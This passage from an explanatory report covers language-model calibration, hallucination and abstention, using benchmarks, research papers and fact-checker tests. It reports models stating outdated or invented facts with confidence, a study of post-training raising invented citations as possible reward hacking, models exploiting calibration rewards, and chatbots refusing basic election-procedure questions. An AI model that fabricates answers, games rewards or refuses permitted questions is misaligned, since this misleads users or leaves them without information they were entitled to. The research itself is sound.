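| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 96 |

An overconfident model's calibration error falls as it gets more answers right, even if its confidence stays the same. Gemini's error is 29 points lower than that of the much weaker Nova Pro, but it is also closer to the error it would have if it always claimed to be certain. GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had lower errors than their accuracy alone would explain. So did the second entry on the December leaderboard, which had an error of 20 with an accuracy of 46.5%, almost the same as Gemini's. Newer versions don't always have lower errors. An earlier copy of the table, in *Humanity's Last Exam*,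 lists an error of 46 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, one point lower than Claude Opus 4.7's.

The exam also makes models look worse than they would on ordinary questions, because its organizers accepted a question for review only if several leading models of the time had answered it incorrectly. A 2025 investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions might be wrong. When the answer key is wrong, a model that is justifiably 95% confident can appear overconfident. But neither point explains why two models with the same accuracy on the same questions have errors of 20 and 51.

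Calibration figures are scarce for the newest models. Scale's entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 gives an accuracy of 46.1% but no calibration error. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answers 80.2% of HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. A model with that accuracy could state 100% confidence in every answer and still have a calibration error of only about 20 percentage points.

### Confidence in its own answers

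Some of the overconfidence depends on whose answer the model is rating. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave models a question and one of its four answer options, then asked how likely that option was to be right. The option appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They measured confidence as a percentage, as a phrase from "very low" to "very high", and as the probability of the token "true" when the model judged the answer.

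On MMLU, the models' average confidence in an answer was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on the measure, when it was presented as their own rather than the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, leading a model to trust the user's answer more. Only one of the four options can be right, so confidence in all four should add up to 100%. The totals were 135% to 243% when the answers came from the user and 198% to 315% when they appeared as the model's own.

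They propose showing the model its answer as if the user had supplied it, and only then asking for a confidence. On MMLU this lowered ECE by an average of 10 points with the "true" token, 18 with percentages and 26 with phrases. GPT-5.2 improved by 8 to 11 points. The person with the tribunal letter could try this by starting a new chat and writing, "The question is when this appeal is due, and the proposed answer is 30 March. How likely is that to be correct?"

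The gains come with two qualifications. In the main experiment, the team presented each of the four options as the model's own answer, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and almost any drop in confidence would improve the score. When the questions had no fixed options, the average gain was 6 to 18 points. Lowering confidence on every answer would also reduce ECE without helping to tell right answers from wrong ones. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' plots, the confidence levels for right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

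The label may not be the whole explanation, either. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave models various answers without saying who had written them. The models' stated confidence still tended to be higher for their own wrong answers, and it barely differed between correct answers and plausible wrong ones. A model that assigns 30 March a high enough probability to generate it will probably also rate it as believable when someone else proposes it.

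### Separate signals inside the model

A model's internal numbers may contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. As a model processes a question, each of its layers produces numbers called activations. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) had three models with seven or eight billion parameters answer each question 50 times to get a success rate per question. They then fitted a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, to predict the success rate. They fitted a second probe to predict the confidence that the model would state.

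Both probes worked. In one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the accuracy probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rate, even though the probe used only activations from before the answer began. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which would be 1 if they were identical and 0 if they were perpendicular, stayed below 0.04, so moving the activations along one direction would change the other probe's output very little.

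Miao and Ungar tested whether the confidence direction has a causal effect by adding it to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model generated its rating. On math problems, Mistral 7B's average stated confidence ranged from 23% to 99% depending on how much they added. They then used the accuracy probe to choose the amount for each question. This reduced ECE from 35.1 to 3.3 points for Mistral, from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

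Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains the information but its stated confidence doesn't reflect it. This may be slightly too strong, because they trained the probe on the correct answers. The probe may have learned which kinds of problem are hard for the model, which is useful but different from detecting that a particular answer is wrong. The signals may also not be separate in larger models. In LifeEval, the reasoning models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, which would be hard to achieve if that confidence were unrelated to the grounds for it.

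When Miao and Ungar asked the model in a single prompt both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem, the two directions came to oppose each other, with a cosine similarity of −0.63. They suggest that reasoning interferes with the rating, but the request to solve the problem seems a more likely cause, because they asked for the rating first and read the activations before the model had generated anything. Either way, the result favors asking for the confidence separately. Steering the activations requires access to the model's internals, so customers of hosted models can't do it themselves.

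### When the measuring method decides the winner

Studies disagree on whether token confidence or stated confidence is better. Kim and Kang show that the result can depend on what text precedes the answer when its token probability is measured. They used five open-weight models and four sets of questions, for 20 combinations, and varied only this text, keeping every answer, stated confidence and correctness label fixed. In one case the text was little more than the bare question. In another it was the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability.

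| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token confidence after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token confidence after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than token confidence does in the second row, but worse in the third, although the answers are the same. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the change of text must have changed how the scores rank the answers, not just raised or lowered them all.

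The two ECE averages are similar even though the token scores behind them are very different. After the bare question, token confidence averaged 15%, usually well below accuracy. After the original prompt, it averaged 73% and was above accuracy in all 20 combinations. Low scores look well calibrated on a hard test and high scores on an easy one, so the choice of questions also affects the result. The better measure clearly changed in eight of the 20 combinations by ECE, and in eight by AUROC.

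This is probably because models tend to answer a bare question with a full sentence. A model that would normally begin "The last day to file is" gives a low probability to starting with "23", even if it has learned the rule well. Kim and Kang's results fit this explanation. Adding an instruction to give only a short answer removed most of the difference in AUROC, even when the prompt didn't mention confidence. Switching between that prompt and the original one didn't clearly change which measure was better in any combination.

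A ranking of confidence methods means little unless it specifies the text that came before the answer. Comparing models by token confidence also means little if one team measured it after a bare question and another after a full prompt. Stated confidence has a similar weakness. In Kim and Kang's tests, it changed when they supplied the same correct answer in a different accepted spelling.

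## Missing information presented as knowledge

A model can also sound sure when the question has no plain answer. Suppose the person with the tribunal letter asks when the appeal is due but doesn't mention the date on the letter. A clerk would ask for it, but a model may assume a date and work out a deadline from that. The right response depends on what is missing:

| What is missing | Example | Right response |
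|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | "Will I win my appeal?" | Abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that the information is missing or unknown |
| The model never learned the fact | "Which clerk is handling my case?" | Look it up, or admit not knowing |
| The fact may be out of date | "How long do people have to appeal?" | Say how old the information is, and check for a newer rule |
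| The user left out a detail | "When is my appeal due?" | Ask for the date on the letter |
| The question assumes something false | "How should I use my 28 days?" | Correct it: the period is now 21 days |

Chatbots have made such mistakes on everyday questions. When the British consumer organization Which? asked how to calculate capital gains tax, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted rates that had not applied since October 2024. ChatGPT suggested tracing a lost pension through the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. In another test by Which?, ChatGPT gave advice based on a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, a type of tax-free savings account, when the real allowance was £20,000.

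Leaving a detail out of a question can be dangerous. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned.

### Why rare facts produce errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. They argue that models produce such plausible false statements, called hallucinations, because pre-training leads to errors on rare facts, most tests of models reward guessing, and developers optimize models for those tests.

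For the first premise, they compare generating answers with sorting them. Take a list of statements, half of them valid and half random plausible errors. A model can sort the list by accepting any statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. If it sorts badly, it must also generate errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and wrong answers to a question, and δ measures the model's miscalibration at the sorting threshold. For a birthday, the right date and "I don't know" are valid and the other 364 dates are wrong, so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. δ tends to be small because pre-training favors good calibration. A model that knows nothing about a group of birthdays will sort about half of the statements about them wrongly, so nearly every date it generates for them could be wrong.

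How many birthdays a model has to guess depends on how often each one appears in its training text. Einstein's appears many times, while others appear once, perhaps in an obituary, or never. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of facts seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If 20 of every 100 birthdays mentioned in the text appear only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next person asked about is not in the text. No pattern links people to their birthdays, so the model can only guess the missing ones. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a model with only pre-training to get at least 20% of such birthdays wrong.

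That figure is approximate because the full theorem also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This lowers the minimum from 20% to about 8% with a million examples and to about 18% with 100 million.

According to *Innovation* (2026), the earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which the 2025 paper extends, has no notion of truth. It defines a fact as any statement found in the kind of text the model learns from, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, but it assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues reply that training on real text, which does contain errors, should lead models to make even more errors.

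This reply is reasonable, but rarity explains only some of the cases in the table. The tribunal's old 28-day rule may appear thousands of times in the training text, and a model that repeats it is wrong because the rule changed. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition of an error doesn't cover questions whose meaning depends on something the user left out.

The theorem doesn't make hallucinations inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid hallucinating by saying "I don't know" to any question those tools can't answer. A model with web search can look up a little-known person's birthday, but if the search finds nothing, the model must still either guess or abstain.

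### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with even a 1% chance of being right is worth 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might give partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

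They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. Let t be the confidence above which a model should answer. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worth on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides and cancelling −pt leaves p > t, so answering is worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is above the threshold.

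For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should give it. At 70%, the answer is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which would put the break-even point at 67%.) In the tribunal example, "23" had a probability of 66.5%. If that were also the chance that the date was right, a model following the rule would give the date at a threshold of 50% but not at 75%.

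Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, a 70% chance on each of another 30 and a 20% chance on each of the last 30.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Score with no penalty | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65 | 30 | −40 |
| Answer above 50% | 59 | 11 | 30 | 59 | 48 | 26 |
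| Answer above 75% | 38 | 2 | 60 | 38 | 36 | 32 |

Each policy scores highest under the penalty it is matched to. The model's knowledge is the same in all three rows, but its accuracy falls from 65% to 38% as it leaves more questions unanswered. A developer who compared models by accuracy alone would choose the one that gives 35 wrong answers.

The penalty should reflect the harm a wrong answer does, which varies by use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that search a set of documents before answering, deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, so a product should answer only when it is at least 80% confident. The products are not told about the penalty, so the test measures how readily they abstain by default. Kalai and colleagues prefer to tell the model the confidence threshold, because a hidden one favors whichever model is already about as cautious as the test requires. With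 a stated threshold, one model could do best at every level by adjusting when it abstains.

Stating the penalty also lets researchers compare a model's decisions with its stated confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses prompts that give the penalty, allow abstention and ask for confidence as a number. A model that states 70% confidence but still answers when the penalty is 3 isn't following the rule, even if its answer is right. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses penalties of up to 100 points. At the maximum, an answer is worth giving only if it has more than a 99% chance of being right.

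Changing the rewards in training can create new problems. A model rewarded only for matching its confidence to its accuracy could earn full marks by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models do exploit poorly designed rewards that combine accuracy and confidence. These models were less accurate than models trained for accuracy alone, mainly on harder questions.

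### Do rewards explain the guessing?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that rewards can't be the main cause, because a language model always has to generate a next token. On this view, rewards change the style of the text, but the model still has to produce it.

Training can make a model more or less likely to say "I don't know", as it can with any other sequence of tokens. To say it at the right times, the model also needs information about when to abstain, and there is some evidence that it has this. Miao and Ungar could predict a model's success rate from its activations before it began to answer, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to abstain.

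Invented citations have turned up in court filings. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used invented citations to test the role of rewards, putting 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to 12 open-weight models from different stages of training. Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations also sharply increased the rate in post-trained models but not in those with only pre-training, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

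These findings fit the idea that post-training rewards answers that look well supported. However, Naboulsi acknowledges that the post-trained models may have been following the instruction to cite something. Models with only pre-training often don't answer the question, which may explain part of their low rate.

Before collecting any data, Naboulsi also made the more specific prediction that post-training would increase invention most where invention was most tempting. The original 12 models didn't show this pattern, and adding three more didn't change the result. The original test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, and the larger one had an 83% chance, so the prediction could still be true. Naboulsi concludes that rewards are a possible but unproven cause. To settle the question, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether the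 behavior changed.

### Questions that call for abstention

AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, covers a wider range of questions. It combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer directly. These involve unknown answers, false premises, outdated facts, matters of opinion, missing background and unclear requests. The researchers created some of them by deleting the information needed to solve a math or science problem.

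The study tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. A model could abstain by saying "I don't know", adding a caveat, or pointing out what was missing. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a medical set with missing details. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models may come from judging errors.

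Training models to reason made them less likely to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on math and science, where they gave more right answers. They often invented the missing information. They sometimes expressed doubt in their working text but still gave a definite final answer. Giving one of the reasoning models up to eight times as many tokens for thinking improved its accuracy but generally did not change how well it abstained.

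The researchers also tested Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of post-training. Training on example answers, and then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, mostly increased abstention, except when background information was missing. The next stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, reduced abstention. This supports the argument about rewards, because that stage grades answers more or less as right or wrong. But the stage also used different data, so the reward may not be the only cause.

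A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, without causing many more unnecessary abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it solves the underlying problem. Still, a company using someone else's model can write such a prompt, even though it usually can't change how the model was trained.

### Recent results when wrong answers cost points

Some newer tests do penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, asks factual questions about fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model's net score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. A wrong answer loses one point and a skipped question loses none, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 50%.

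Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test at its highest effort setting, with 79% right and a net score of 67. This implies that it got about 12% wrong and declined to answer or only partly answered the other 9%. The table also lists two models from earlier in 2026, which Artificial Analysis tested on the first version of the benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 was tested on version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the two earlier models' scores are comparable with each other but not with its score.

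| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld or partial | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 | 49% |

GPT-5.5 gave slightly more right answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but many more wrong ones. If each wrong answer loses k points, their scores are 57 − 37k and 55 − 22k, so GPT-5.5 scores higher only if k is below 2/15, or about 0.13. That makes it the better choice only for someone who would accept an answer with a 12% chance of being right. The gap also shows that public tests don't fully determine how a model behaves, since OpenAI and Google compete on many of the same benchmarks, yet Google's model declined to answer far more often.

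Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate in the last column by dividing the wrong answers by all the answers that were not right, including partial and withheld ones. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of about 57% is therefore the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right. It answered only about 12% of all questions wrongly.

A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rates on the current list, at 4%, but the next lowest, 8%, belongs to a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. On an older list from Artificial Analysis, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%. A model could get a 1% rate by answering 5% of the questions correctly and 1% incorrectly and declining to answer the other 94%, though few people would find such a model useful.

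Claude Fable 5.2, the leading model, would score 43 points with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer. With a penalty of 9, which corresponds to a threshold of 90%, it would score −29, which is worse than the zero a model would get by never answering. Claude might withhold more answers if the instructions stated the higher penalty, but its ordinary behavior would be too risky for a task where one wrong answer cancels out the benefit of nine right ones.

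### Medical questions with uncertain or missing details

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, August 2026) reports two experiments on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The models tested were GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small open-weight models, all at least a year old at publication.

The first experiment added warnings to the questions. The mildest said that some clinical details might be incomplete, and the strongest said that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. Compared with no warning, the strongest one changed no model's accuracy by more than 2.4 percentage points and lowered no model's average confidence by more than about four.

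The vague warnings didn't remove any details, so a doctor who could answer the original question could still answer it with a warning attached, and might reasonably feel just as sure. The paper nonetheless treats the steady confidence as a failure to recognize uncertainty. Its abstract also reports that accuracy fell as uncertainty increased, but its results for this experiment don't show that.

The second experiment removed the right option and replaced it with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Choosing this option counted as abstaining.

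| Model | Abstained | Wrong with high confidence | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 42.8% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 42.4% | 87% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 76.0% | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 18.6% | 69% |

High confidence here means above 80%. The fifth model, Llama 3 8B, abstained on 15.6% of the questions, but the paper's other figures for it are inconsistent, with more high-confidence wrong answers than wrong answers in total.

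GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but it gave fewer than half as many wrong answers with high confidence. Its average confidence was also about 12 points lower than on the unchanged questions. A test that counted only abstentions would rank GPT-5 below GPT-4o, although GPT-5's stated confidence gave more warning to users who could see it.

The wording of the new option may have lowered the abstention rates. The questions still contained all their clinical details, so a student who knew the missing answer would want to choose "none of these", not "insufficient information". *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) offers "None of the other answers is correct" when it removes the right answer, and "There is not enough information to answer this question" when it removes information from the question. For open-ended questions, it also accepts a reply that asks the user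 for the missing detail, which is closer to what a clinician would do.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that giving models an explicit option to abstain improved the safety of their medical answers far more than altering the questions did. Larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little. A chat window doesn't list an option to abstain, so results from multiple-choice tests may overstate how often a model would abstain in conversation.

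### Twenty-two questions over ten weeks

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. These were questions that ordinary people might ask, ranging from simple facts to disputed civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People scored the answers for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which included balance.

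Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. But the chatbots sometimes presented old figures as current or did not account for a policy change. An old figure can be worse than none for someone checking what benefits they can claim, because it gives them no reason to keep looking.

Several models also gave a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. If our tribunal allowed 21 days in England and 28 in Scotland, a person in Glasgow might not mention where they live because they don't know it matters. The model could ask, or it could give both periods and say where each applies.

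Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Daily testing can reveal such changes but not their cause, which might be random sampling, a new search result or an update to the product. The 22 questions are also too few, and too deliberately chosen, to give a general error rate for chatbots.

In an earlier trial, which Full Fact reported in August 2026, chatbots made 39 major errors in five months when asked about false claims circulating online. Most of the models labelled an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair flight as real. Some models corrected their errors days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept giving wrong information. When a claim is only hours old, there may be no reliable account to find, and the right response is that nobody has verified it yet.

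The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, tested language models on questions about UK public services. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the models tried to answer almost every question and rarely indicated that they lacked the information.

### The cost of refusing or hedging

A model can also abstain when it should answer. Before the UK general election of 4 July 2024, the fact-checking organization Logically Facts asked Microsoft's Copilot when the election was, who could vote and how to vote. Each time, Copilot replied that it couldn't respond to the topic and suggested a web search. Google's Gemini gave similar replies. The answers were public and easy to find, but both companies had restricted what their chatbots said about elections.

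The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* compared three chatbots on 100 questions in the two weeks before the same election. ChatGPT-4o generally answered, while Gemini often declined. Declining avoids giving false information, but it can leave someone without basic facts such as the polling date. Gemini's restriction also applied equally to simple questions about procedure and disputed political claims, although the risk of error was very different.

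In the example of 100 questions, raising the threshold from 50% to 75% avoided nine wrong answers but also withheld 21 right ones. The higher threshold is worth using only if a wrong answer does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is probably true for a drug dose, but probably not for the name of a film.

The rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues gives an abstention zero points, as if it cost the user nothing. If it costs the user a points, and a wrong answer costs k, answering pays when

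p > (k − a)/(k + 1)

With k = 3 and a = 0, the threshold is 75%, as before. If leaving the user without an answer loses 1 point, perhaps because the user can't easily check elsewhere, the threshold falls to 50%. A model with a 66.5% chance of having the right tribunal date should then give the date.

Hedging also has drawbacks. If a model has the letter and the current rules in front of it, it can easily calculate the deadline, and telling the person to consult a lawyer would waste time and perhaps money. If the model adds the same warning to every answer, it can't help the person decide which answers to check.

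A model often has better choices than a firm answer or a refusal. Kalai and colleagues point out that it can leave out a detail it isn't sure of, for example by giving a birthday as "sometime in autumn" instead of inventing a date. In the tribunal example, the possible deadlines were 16, 23 and 30 March. A model that couldn't tell which was right could say so, explain that the filing period has changed, and advise the person to file by 16 March, which would meet all three deadlines.

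## What repeated answers can and cannot show

A model that is unsure whether a deadline is 16, 23 or 30 March may still give one firm date. Asking the question again can reveal that uncertainty. Someone who asks ten times and gets three different dates learns that the model is unsure, but not which date is right. A tester who already knows that the deadline is 23 March can also use the ten replies to estimate how often the model answers this question correctly.

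We can therefore use repetition to measure reliability when we know the answer, and to estimate how uncertain the answer is when we don't. These two uses are easiest to confuse when all ten replies agree. The tester can check whether the date is right, but the person with the letter knows only that the replies agree.

### Right once or right every time

Testers have two common ways to score repeated attempts. pass@k counts an item as solved if at least one of k attempts is right, and pass^k requires all k to be right. pass@k makes sense when there is a way to pick out a right attempt, such as running tests on a program. pass^k better reflects the situation of a user who will act on whichever answer they get.

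Suppose a model is right 97% of the time. If every attempt at every item has the same independent 3% chance of failing, then

pass@k = 1 − 0.03^k

pass^k = 0.97^k

At the other extreme, the model fails the same 3% of items every time and never fails the rest, so both measures stay at 97% for any k. A model could also fall between these extremes, for example by getting 6% of the items right half the time and the rest every time.

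| Where the errors fall | One attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 | pass^16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% chance of error on every item | 97% | nearly 100% | 88.5% | 61.4% |
| Even chance on 6% of items | 97% | 99.6% | 94.4% | 94.0% |
| Certain error on 3% of items | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The first row has the lowest pass^k that an average of 97% allows, and the last row has the highest. With errors like those in the first row, any answer could be wrong, but asking again after a wrong answer nearly always gives a right one. With errors like those in the last row, most users never see a mistake, but the few who do get a wrong answer every time they ask.

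### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released a test built around pass^k on 24 November 2026. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary prompts. One prompt requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic.

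To pass a family under the family pass^4 measure, a model must answer all four prompts correctly on all four attempts. That takes 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*), though the measure's name might suggest only four.

The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and all five scored 100% on family pass@4, the lenient version of the measure. On the strict version, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on the strict version. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families on the strict version, and the weakest model passed 18.6%, even though it scored about 99% on the lenient version.

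These scores imply that the models' errors cluster in certain families. If Astra's errors were independent, it would have got all 16 answers right in only 70% of families. Even a model with 98% accuracy would have managed only 72%, and all five leaders did better than that. But the errors weren't fixed, because the models could also solve the families where they made them. The pattern is closer to the middle row of the table than to either extreme.

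DeepMind sampled each prompt six times. The usual way to get a four-attempt score from six samples is to calculate the share of all possible sets of four in which every answer is right. If a model gets five of the six right, five of the 15 possible sets leave out the wrong answer, so the prompt scores one third. The published figures fit this method, since 92.4% of 136 families is 125.7, which isn't a whole number.

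The way the team chose the questions matters more for the headline result. The team kept a seed question only if at least one of five older models failed it at least once in four tries, so each question had 20 chances to qualify. If every attempt had a 3% chance of failing, a question would qualify 46% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, it would qualify only 2% of the time. The exam therefore contains far more troublesome questions than a random collection of simple ones would, and the 80.5% to 92.4% range probably understates how reliably these models answer ordinary simple questions. The gap between the single-attempt and whole-family scores would probably also be smaller on ordinary questions, because questions that a model always gets right add nothing to the gap.

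The filter may also have affected the ranking. Google and Anthropic each had two models among the five and OpenAI had one, so a question that was hard for Gemini or Claude had more chances to be included. OpenAI's newer models took the top two places on single attempts. Their lead may be real, but the filter could have helped them a little.

Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at these questions, below the leading models. At least three of four raters had to answer each seed question correctly for it to be included. A person with an independent 9.2% chance of error on each answer would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. The exam shows that models give inconsistent answers to questions most people find easy, but a fair comparison would require people to answer each question 16 times too.

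Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers. Most often, the model misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. Longer thinking helped much less with images than with text. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 228 text-only prompts, or 42% of the total. These prompts can account for at most 27% of the errors, so people who only type questions should see this kind of failure less often than the overall scores suggest.

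Rojas also warns that a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time can fail most tasks with many steps. At 97% per step, a task of 23 steps or more would fail more often than not, assuming that errors are independent and nothing corrects them. If errors cluster, as they do in the exam, more tasks will finish without an error and the rest will fail more predictably.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a tester runs a question n times and sees no failure. The true failure rate p could still be above zero, because a model that fails occasionally can have a clean run of luck. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we can ask when this chance falls to 5%:

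(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on p at 95% confidence is about 3/n.

| Clean runs | Limit by the 3/n rule | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |

Ten runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of one in four. Chishti and colleagues ran each prompt at most five times when they looked for changes in Claude, and five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. One failure in 50 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 9%, considerably higher than the limit for 50 runs without a failure.

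The limit applies only to the exact input the tester repeated, on the version running at the time. Fifty runs of "What is the last day to file?" without an error don't establish a limit for a reworded question. The runs also have to be independent, which is impossible on a fully deterministic server because it always gives the same answer to the same input.

A tester with a limited budget can run each question more times to learn about individual questions, or add questions to get a more precise average. If six samples of one prompt in Humanity's First Exam showed no failures, the true failure rate for that prompt could still be as high as 39%, so the exam is a weak test of any single item. Its averages are much more precise because they cover 136 families, although the margin on Astra's 92.4% is still roughly four points either way. Xu and Wu needed 50 runs of each item to find which ones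 had become worse after an update.

### Estimating doubt from ten answers

Without an answer key, a tester can measure only how much the answers disagree. Counting every difference in wording as a disagreement would exaggerate it, so semantic entropy measures how widely repeated answers spread over different meanings. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* in 2024.

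*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting hallucinations, sets out a simple version. The software first collects several answers to the same question at a temperature above zero. A smaller language model then compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that anyone who accepts one must accept the other. The share of answers in each group becomes its probability p, and the entropy is

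H = −Σ p × ln p

If seven of ten replies to the tribunal question give 23 March, two give 30 March and one gives 16 March, the three groups contribute 0.7 × 0.357, 0.2 × 1.609 and 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230. These add up to an entropy of 0.80. The entropy of ten replies can range from zero, when all give the same date, to 2.30, when all give different dates.

The grouping step can go wrong. "Queens, New York" entails "New York City", but "New York City" doesn't entail "Queens", so a test that requires entailment in both directions would put these two correct answers about Feynman's birthplace in different groups. A program can match "21 days from the date on the letter" with "23 March" only if it has access to the letter.

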